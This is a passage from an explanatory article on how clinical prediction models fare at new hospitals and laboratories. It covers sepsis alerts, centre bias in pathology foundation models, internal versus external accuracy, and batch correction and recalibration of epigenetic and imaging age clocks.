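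Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Relying on the Michigan result could therefore have misled a hospital as badly as relying on Epic's.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from decision trees. It follows a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during live use in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems.

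| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Cases left out because they had no early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUCs are in line with, or better than, Epic's new figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. But all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients beforehand, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version's weights as static. The results are therefore evidence that a locally adjusted model can work well. They don't show how well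 a fixed model would perform at new sites, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the model without the adjustment.

Even after adjustment, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of its cases, which an AUC cannot show. Michigan's results also overstate how well the model works, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases amounts to about 42 per cent of all cases.

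Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it during a long and complicated stay. That fits the higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth. At all four sites, however, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

### Tissue images that reveal where they came from

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and increasingly scan. Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of these scans but not for any particular diagnosis. The model turns each image patch into a list of numbers, called its representation, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers.

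Stains and scanners differ between hospitals, so the same tissue can look different, which is a measurement shift. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on about 2,000 patches, covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated

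robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all patches. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1 (it scored 1.2). In the other nine, two patches were more likely to be close together because they came from the same centre than because they showed the same cancer. A simple classifier trained on the representations of a model called Phikon-v2 identified the centre correctly 99 per cent of the time and the cancer type 83 per cent of the time.

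A representation can encode which centre a patch came from without harming the diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar patches. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the patches responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the patch being classified. For Phikon-v2, over 95 per cent of the closest of these patches came from the same centre.

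Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested the effect on diagnosis in four tasks, such as telling benign from malignant skin tumours, each with slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and varied the link between hospital and diagnosis, which they measured with Cramér's V. If each hospital supplies half the slides and half of all slides are malignant, V is the difference between the two hospitals' proportions of malignant slides. It is 0 when both proportions are 50 per cent, 0.5 when they are 75 and 25 per cent, and 1 when all the malignant slides come from one hospital. The test slides always had a V of 0, so recognising the hospital would not help a model diagnose them.

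Accuracy fell as V rose across models and tasks. Averaged over the whole range of V and all four tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 65 per cent for the weakest combination of model and classifier to 85 per cent for the strongest. For comparison, a system that starts at 90 per cent and falls steadily to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, would average 70 per cent. The two foundation models trained on text as well as images, CONCH and KEEP, did best. ComBat, the batch-correction program, made results worse in 34 of 48 combinations.

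A V of 1 is extreme, but the published counts give a V of about 0.49 for the link between hospital and pneumonia in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images. In the most unbalanced of the five engineered sets, V was only about 0.22 because pneumonia was rare, yet that was enough to produce a gap of 0.26 between internal and external accuracy.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) reports that several foundation models coped fairly well in controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. But hospitals differ in more than stain and scanner, and a good average can hide failures on individual images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that every patch-level model it covers had some images for which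 technical similarity outweighed biological similarity.

### Does internal accuracy predict external accuracy?

A model usually does worse on new data, but developers could still choose well if the model that did best on familiar data also did best on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on photographs, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. The points fell close to a straight line once they rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. In nine of the ten pairs of datasets that they list as following the pattern, the line explained at least 94 per cent of the variation. Old and new methods lay on the same line, and training on more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

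A simple case shows how a line can arise. Suppose the measurements of ill patients scatter around a point μ and those of healthy patients around −μ, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A model with weights θ, scaled to length 1, calls a patient ill if θ·x is positive. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, the centre for ill patients moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, the centre for healthy patients moves to the opposite point, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

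Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

If Δ points in a random direction and there are many measurements, θ·Δ is close to zero for any model chosen without knowledge of Δ. All models then lie on a line with a slope of α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 80 per cent accuracy on the old data gets 72 per cent on the new data, one with 95 per cent gets 87.5 per cent, and one with 99 per cent gets 95 per cent. Every model loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

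Hospital data can easily violate the condition on Δ. When a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, some models learn to use it, and the data at the next hospital differ along the direction those models use. For them θ·Δ is far from zero, so two models with the same internal accuracy can have very different accuracy at other hospitals.

The one hospital example in the study by Miller and colleagues was an exception to the linear relation between internal and external accuracy. The models had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy internally, external accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, but artificially altering the training images more strongly reduced it. The linear relation also weakened when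 the spread of the new data changed more in some directions than in others. It explained 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy when plain random noise was added to photographs, compared with 93 per cent when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs.

Models with better internal accuracy can even do worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this reversal in real datasets, where choosing by the internal score would miss the model that does best on new data. Zech's engineered hospital pairs also show a reversal, although the training sets differed between models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved for linear models that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause it. Fitting the wrong labels puts weight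 on features that have little effect in familiar data but reduce accuracy when they shift. Hospital labels are often wrong. When tested, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from the written reports missed 7 of 41 pneumonia reports and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 others.

More recent medical results show a moderate correlation between a model's accuracy on the source dataset and its accuracy on the target dataset. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares models that classify blood cells. Across 12 pairs of datasets, the median rank correlation was 0.45 with a linear classifier and 0.65 with one that copies the label of the most similar cell. Source accuracy is therefore useful for discarding poor models but a weak basis for choosing among good ones.

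Measuring external accuracy usually requires outcomes from the new hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate it without those outcomes, using how often pairs of models agree on the old and the new data. The method depends on the linear relation, so it is least reliable where models share a shortcut, because they may then agree and all be wrong.

### Do larger pretrained models narrow the gap?

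According to the equation, a model could rise above the line if its earlier training had already covered the kind of change that occurs at the new site. Pretraining on varied images might provide that coverage, and in some medical tasks it does. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports Dice scores for networks that outline structures in three-dimensional scans. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect.

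| Network | Familiar centres | Held-out centre | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.882 | 0.833 | 0.049 |
| Same design, trained from scratch | 0.876 | 0.796 | 0.080 |

An internal test would have shown almost no difference between the two, yet pretraining removed over a third of the loss. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same pattern. An adapted foundation model had no advantage over specialised ones on familiar data but beat them on average on all eight external datasets, though it did better on only 55 to 62 per cent of individual external images.

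These comparisons support pretraining, but not necessarily pretraining on more data. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) reports that pathology models trained on over 100 million image patches performed about as well across changes of source as models trained on far fewer. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) tested 19 models on independent cohorts and concludes that the diversity of the training data matters more than the volume. In chest X-rays, *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that one model got worse on an outside dataset as its developers added pretraining data, while another improved. That dataset was small, so neither trend is certain.

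The training objective also matters. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes extra training that makes models less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. This training raised the average score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 on a robustness benchmark covering 34 medical centres. (These scores are not comparable with those from de Jong and colleagues' test, which is a different benchmark.) The improvement did not require larger models, which suggests that much of their sensitivity came from how they had been trained.

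### Outcomes that depend on the hospital

Researchers test a model on outcome data that hospitals produce. Mount Sinai's positive pneumonia labels included cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, whereas the other two sources were stricter. Hospitals also bill for sepsis in different ways. A model may therefore appear to fail at a new site because the hospital there defines the disease differently.

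A shortcut that also works at other hospitals is harder to catch. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. If other hospitals treat the condition in the same way, the model would pass external validation at all of them and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. To reveal this error, a test would have to use only images taken before treatment.

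Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis without any alert, and that a model flags 600 patients, including 300 of the 500. It catches 60 per cent of cases, and half its alerts are right. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent 100 of the cases, 400 remain, and the model flagged 200 of them. The model now seems to catch 50 per cent of cases, and only a third of its alerts seem right, because the prevented cases count as false alarms.

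Alerts can also increase the number of recorded sepsis cases. The definition Wong and colleagues used requires organ dysfunction, a culture of body fluid and repeated antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and that patient will then be recorded as having sepsis. If this happened to 100 of the flagged patients while treatment prevented 100 real cases, the recorded total would still be 500 and the model's measured accuracy would be the same as at the start.

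Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their results, but give two reasons to think the effect was small: the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. The first reason is weak because the two effects can cancel. Running both versions silently would have been a better test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

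Medical practice also changes over time. As heart surgery became safer, EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated the risk of death. New scanners, treatments and definitions can each make a model out of date. The sepsis study covered the period straight after installation, which lasted 17 months in Oregon but only two at Emory, so it provides little evidence about later years.

Feedback from treatment could also affect clocks that predict death or disease. If doctors began treating people with high age gaps more intensively and the treatment worked, the gap would predict death less well because fewer of those people would die early.

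## Which corrections carry a model to new data?

A clinic that wants to use a published model can rarely train its own, but it can often correct the published one. Some corrections need no data from the new site because the developers make them in advance. Others need unlabelled samples (measurements without outcomes), blood samples measured on both the old and new platforms, or people whose outcomes are known.

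### Training on more laboratories

Suppose a second CpG site changes with age exactly as the site in the one-site clock does, with independent noise of the same size, but its readings also shift between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.04. Data from a single laboratory can't reveal this shift, so least squares gives each site a weight of 88 years. In a new laboratory, the shift at the second site then typically moves everyone's clock age by 3.5 years. If the training data come from many laboratories, the shifts act as extra noise at the second site. Least squares then gives the first site a weight of 112 years and the second a weight of 56, and the typical offset falls to 2.2 years.

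The broader training raises the RMSE in the original laboratory from 5.3 to 5.6 years but lowers it in a new one from 6.3 to 6.0, so someone who tested only on internal data would choose the clock that does worse in the new laboratory. The benefit depends on the laboratories having studied people of similar ages. If one measured children and another pensioners, the shift at the second laboratory could itself predict age.

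Privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling their data. Federated learning instead sends the model from centre to centre and leaves the records where they are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction*, found that age clocks built this way had lower errors than clocks built at each centre alone. They measured the error on held-out samples from the participating centres, so the result shows the value of more data but not how well the clocks would work at other centres.

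### Clocks built from principal components

Principal-component clocks address a different problem, noise at individual sites. Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues (2022), in *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks*, started from 78,464 sites. They subtracted each site's training average and factorised the resulting matrix X, which has a row for each person and a column for each site:

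X = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a principal component, a pattern in which many sites rise and fall together. Multiplying a person's centred readings by V gives that person's score on every component. The team then ran the elastic net on the scores instead of the sites. For a new person with readings x,

clock age = β₀ + (x − m)Vβ

where the averages m, the patterns V and the weights β all come from the training data. The result is still a weighted sum of methylation levels, with Vβ as the weights, but it spreads the weight over tens of thousands of sites. A change of one standard deviation at a typical site moves an ordinary clock by 0.07 years and a principal-component clock by 0.003.

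If the one-site clock's weight of 155.7 years is spread equally over n similar sites, independent noise of 0.02 at each site adds a random error of 3.1/√n years, which is 3.1 for one site and 0.03 for ten thousand. But if a new platform reads every site 0.02 too high, the clock is off by 3.1 years whatever n is.

The published results fit this pattern. Higgins-Chen and colleagues applied six clocks to 36 blood samples that a laboratory had measured twice. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.9 to 2.4 years with the original clocks and 0.3 to 0.8 years with the new versions. For PhenoAge, the largest difference fell from 8.6 years to 1.6. Discarding unreliable sites and retraining helped much less, leaving some PhenoAge estimates more than four years apart. The team calculated that using the new versions in a trial that measures clock age before and after treatment could reduce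 the number of participants needed by a factor of 1.35 to 10, depending on the clock.

The principal-component versions of the clocks still had shifts shared by many sites. The team split blood from eight people into three batches and found similar batch offsets in the original and principal-component clocks. A simple batch correction then brought the principal-component estimates into close agreement, but not the original estimates, which were still noisy. In saliva, the offsets differed in direction between people, perhaps because the cell mixture changed between tubes, so no single correction could remove them.

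The steadiness carries over to new chips, as Lussier and colleagues found when they measured the same children on three arrays. But it did not guarantee accuracy when Wang and colleagues ran the older clocks, without recalibration, on the five outside cohorts they used to test their neural network, GT-Mamba. The principal-component version of Horvath's clock had a larger error than the original in all four cohorts measured on the 450K chip. Its error was smaller only in the EPIC cohort (6.4 years against 9.9), where the team's method of filling in missing sites may have affected both clocks.

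Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues also found that the method brought no consistent gain in accuracy in the admixed MAGENTA cohorts. This is unsurprising, because a genetic variant that raises methylation will raise the reading every time the laboratory repeats the measurement. A second reason is that Higgins-Chen and colleagues trained five of their six clocks, including their version of Horvath's, to reproduce the original clock's estimates, partly because they lacked some of the original data, so a good copy of Horvath's clock will also reproduce its systematic errors.

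Needing so many sites is a practical weakness. Zhuang and colleagues report that Illumina's smaller Screening Array lacks 65 per cent of the 78,464. If the software fills in the missing sites with training averages, those sites contribute nothing to differences between people. Retraining on the remaining 27,356 sites might make some clocks usable. In Higgins-Chen's experiments, 5,000 randomly chosen sites were enough for a principal-component version of Horvath's clock, but PhenoAge needed 50,000 to predict mortality as well as possible.

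### Special training for unseen domains

Domain generalisation methods train on several labelled sources, called domains, and try to keep only the relations that hold in all of them. One such method, CORAL, pushes a neural network's internal features towards the same means and covariances in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation instead looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Each method makes an assumption about what stays constant across domains. CORAL's assumption would suit cohorts of different ages poorly, because any feature that tracks age should have a different mean in an older cohort.

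Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and gave every method the same number of tuning attempts. Ordinary training did as well as the special methods, despite years of reported progress with them. It also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, although some of that gain may come from the larger network they used.

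Much of the earlier confusion came from how developers tuned their models. They can choose settings on held-out samples from the training domains, which assumes that the new domain will be similar. They can leave out one whole domain at a time, which assumes that the new domain is another draw from the same pool. Or they can tune on the test domain, which lets the test data influence the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) traced the uneven results of specialised methods largely to differences in the complexity of the models they produced, and recommended ordinary training with a penalty chosen by leaving out whole domains. A clock builder can follow that advice by fitting an elastic net and choosing its penalty by leaving out one cohort at a time.

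Results from 2026 are slightly more favourable to the special methods. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They conclude that the special methods improve only marginally on ordinary training and that no method is consistently best. However, three of the eight special methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons with several training domains. MOOSA's advantage ranged from 1.0 percentage point in judging sentiment to 8.3 points in diagnosing faulty motors (78.2 per cent against 69.9), though networks trained on the target motors themselves scored 99.9 per cent. Another method, MBCD, led in two of the four comparisons on kitchen videos but came last on the motors. None of these tasks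 involved health data, so the results are weak evidence about which method would suit a clock.

Research has meanwhile moved to large pretrained models. In image segmentation, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a shift from learning robust features during training to preserving those that a pretrained model already has. Combining several models also often helps substantially, according to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025). However, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that data leakage often compromises tests of generalisation, since the pretraining data may cover much of the web and already include the supposedly unseen domain.

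### Batch correction with ComBat

Once a site has measured some samples, analysts can compare their distribution with that of the training data. The crudest correction centres the new readings on the training averages. ComBat, the standard program for methylation data, does something more refined. For a person in batch b, it models the reading at site j as

x = αⱼ + βⱼz + γ_jb + δ_jb ε

Here αⱼ is the general level at the site, z is any characteristic that the analyst wants to preserve, such as age, and βⱼ is its effect. The batch adds an offset γ_jb and multiplies the noise ε by δ_jb. The program estimates these quantities and returns

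x* = (x − αⱼ − βⱼz − γ_jb) / δ_jb + αⱼ + βⱼz

With ten samples in a batch, the estimates of the batch's offset and spread at any one site are poor. ComBat therefore puts the sites on a common scale and pulls each site's estimates towards the typical values for that batch. This works well if the batch has affected many sites in a similar way.

The formula can't separate a batch effect from a biological difference that coincides with the batch. Suppose a laboratory measures two batches of people, with average ages of 40 and 60, and there is no technical difference between the batches. Their average readings on the one-site clock are 0.40 and 0.50. If the analyst leaves age out of z, ComBat treats the gap as a batch effect and moves both averages to 0.45. The clock then estimates an average age of 50 for both groups, compared with 42 and 58 before the correction.

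Putting the outcome into z protects a real signal but can also create a false one. For example, one batch might contain 45 patients and 5 controls, and another 5 patients and 45 controls, when the disease has no effect on the age gap, which has a standard deviation of 5 years. Only comparisons within a batch can separate the effect of disease from that of batch, and they depend heavily on the ten people in the minority groups, so the estimated difference between patients and controls has a standard error of 1.67 years. ComBat then shifts both batches so that the corrected data have this same estimated difference. An ordinary test comparing all 50 patients with all 50 controls will now give a standard error of 1.0 year, and will find a "significant" difference about 24 per cent of the time instead of 5. (The calculation leaves out ComBat's pooling across sites and its adjustment of the spread.)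 Keeping batch in the final regression gives the right standard error, but the better remedy is to mix patients and controls evenly when loading the chips.

### Can unlabelled data reveal a model's accuracy?

Importance weighting can estimate a model's error from unlabelled samples, but only if the relation between readings and outcomes hasn't changed.

A classifier trained to tell the original samples from new ones can show that the inputs differ, but not that the model has become less accurate. For example, a new chip may shift the readings at thousands of sites that have zero weight in the clock.

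Other methods estimate a model's accuracy at the new site. One of them, for classifiers, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model is right in 80 per cent of familiar cases, for example, 80 per cent of them lie above the threshold. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy at the new site. This works if confidence is as good a guide to accuracy there as it was before, but a network that has learned to recognise a hospital's equipment may be confident and wrong.

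No method of this kind can succeed without some such assumption. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is right in 90 per cent of cases at a new hospital. At a second hospital with exactly the same inputs but the opposite true answers, it would be right in only 10 per cent. Any procedure that uses only the model and the unlabelled data must return the same estimate of accuracy for both hospitals, so it is badly wrong about at least one. A real hospital won't reverse every diagnosis, but only knowledge from outside the data rules that out. The one-site clock is a milder case, as its readings look alike in the older cohort and in the people picked for high readings, although the RMSEs are 8.6 and 7.1 years.

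Even a little information about outcomes helps. A clinic that knows only the average age of its patients, not each patient's age, can calculate the average error exactly by subtracting that average from the average clock age. It can't calculate the scatter or the slope this way.

### Measuring the same blood twice

If a laboratory has measured some blood samples on both platforms, the simplest correction is to subtract the average difference between the two clock ages. For any clock that is a weighted sum of site values, subtracting the average difference at every site would give the same result, and the same site corrections can be used for several clocks.

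Bridging samples should resemble the people to whom the laboratory will apply the correction. Suppose that a new chip compresses readings towards the middle, so that every level moves 5 per cent of the way to 0.5. A five-year-old has a level of 0.225 on the one-site clock, and the new chip adds 2.1 years to the child's clock age. For a 70-year-old with a level of 0.55, it subtracts 0.4 years. A laboratory that built its bridge from samples like the South African five-year-olds' would subtract 2.1 years from everyone's clock age and make the 70-year-old look 2.5 years younger than on the old chip. With samples from a wider range of ages, it could fit a line and correct the compression as well.

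A bridge can't recover information that the new platform doesn't capture. This limits how well Olink data can be translated into SomaScan data and clocks can be corrected between EPIC versions. A bridge also reproduces any errors the clock made on the old platform, including those due to ancestry or tissue.

### Adjusting the intercept and slope

If the clinic has outcomes for some local people, it can fit the calibration line, age = a + b × clock age, and use it to correct everyone else's clock age. How much this helps depends on the shift. The table shows three corrections to the one-site clock, assuming enough data to estimate each of them precisely.

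| New data | No correction | Readings centred on the training average | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform reads 0.02 too high | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Platform adds noise (SD 0.02) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| People picked for high readings | 7.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Older cohort | 8.6 | 26.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Site gains 0.004 a year | 11.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

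(RMSE in years.)

Centring corrects the faulty platform that has an offset, and it doesn't require anyone's age, but it fails badly in the older cohort. The other faulty platform starts with the same RMSE but cannot be corrected. In the older cohort, correcting only the intercept leaves the clock less accurate than guessing 76 for everyone (RMSE 6.0). Correcting the slope as well lowers the RMSE to 4.8, but mostly by pulling every estimate towards 76, so the corrected clock would work poorly in a cohort of 40-year-olds.

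These corrections can be estimated from few people. Estimating each coefficient from n people raises the mean squared error by a fraction of roughly 1/n, so with 20 local people, estimating the intercept and slope together raises it by about 10 per cent, and the RMSE by about 5 per cent. Estimating the slope is well worth the added error in the older cohort, but not on a platform with a constant offset, where the slope needs no correction.

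### How a correction changed the effect of smoking

Recalibration can also change the result a study set out to measure. Mueller, Starck and colleagues (2026), in *Local and global patterns support medical imaging as a biomarker of ageing*, trained neural networks to predict age from MRI scans of healthy people in the UK Biobank. They then applied the networks to the German National Cohort (NAKO) and asked whether smokers looked older there too. They fitted a linear correction on a tenth of the German participants (765 people for the lungs) and applied it to the rest.

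| | Non-smokers | Smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, before correction | +3.5 | +5.3 | 1.8 |
| Lungs, after correction | −0.3 | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| Whole body, before correction | −0.8 | +0.8 | 1.7 |
| Whole body, after correction | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 |

(Average age gaps in years.)

The correction removed a large offset from the lung ages, as intended. It also cut the difference between smokers and non-smokers by over two fifths, which subtracting a constant could not do. The reason lies in the formula:

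corrected gap = raw gap − (α × calendar age + β)

The constant β cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, leaving α times the difference in average age between smokers and non-smokers. If the two groups had been equally old, the correction would have left the difference at 1.8 years. Mueller and colleagues don't discuss the fall to 1.0, but their networks overestimated the ages of younger people, which makes α negative, so the smokers were probably younger. If α were −0.25, smokers who were three years younger would account for the whole change. If so, the raw figure of 1.8 years was partly an artefact of age, and 1.0 is the better estimate.

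The whole-body result deserves more caution than Mueller and colleagues give it when they call the German results consistent with the British ones. Smokers had larger gaps in both countries, but the corrected whole-body difference was 1.7 years in the UK Biobank, more than twice the German figure.

In other studies the same correction could remove part of a real effect. An analyst who fits the line to everyone and ignores smoking attributes some of the effect of smoking to age. The share of the true difference that disappears is ρ², the squared correlation between group membership and calendar age. For smokers three years younger than the rest, it would be about 2 per cent, which is negligible. If half the participants were instead dementia patients, on average 15 years older than the controls, and ages within each group had a standard deviation of 8 years, ρ² would be 0.47 and the correction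 would erase nearly half of any real difference in brain age. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the line to the controls alone, if their ages overlap with the patients', or by using a single regression with both age and diagnosis.

### Transfer learning

An intercept and a slope can't help if the relation between methylation and age has changed at some sites but not others. Transfer learning adjusts the individual weights, using the old model as a starting point so that a small local dataset is enough. A common version chooses the weights that minimise

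Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ (βⱼ − βⱼ,old)²

over the local people. When λ is very large, the sites keep their old weights. When it is zero, the old clock has no influence, and with more sites than people the fit would mostly follow noise. In between, a weight moves only as far as the local data justify. The developer can choose λ by cross-validation within the local cohort.

Luo, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap*, used transfer learning on blood from 523 children and adolescents in Mexico. Horvath's clock and PedBE, the cheek-cell clock for children, both predicted age poorly in this cohort. The existing clocks use sites from older chips, but the Mexican samples were measured on the EPIC chip, so the team had to adapt to a new platform as well as a new population. They combined the recalibration with two ways of adapting the inputs, one based on neural networks and the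 other on kriging, which estimates missing values from neighbouring ones. The adapted clocks predicted age significantly better than the originals, and improved further when the team added sites that only the newer chip measures. The age gaps also tracked the children's stage of sexual maturation more closely. This is useful evidence because a correction that merely forced clock age towards calendar age would not be expected to produce it.

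The original clocks were trained without Mexican data, however, so they are easy to beat. Two other comparisons would show what transfer learning itself adds: one with the old clock after a simple correction of intercept and slope, and one with a new clock trained only on the local children. If the simple correction did nearly as well, most of the original error was an offset or a wrong scale, which a clinic could fix with a few dozen samples.

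Local retraining can fit a model to the laboratory as well as to the population. For example, the three-site model that Eipel and colleagues refitted to cheek swabs was much less accurate on swabs from other laboratories. A clock adapted to one Mexican cohort would therefore need to be tested on Mexican children whose blood was processed by another laboratory.
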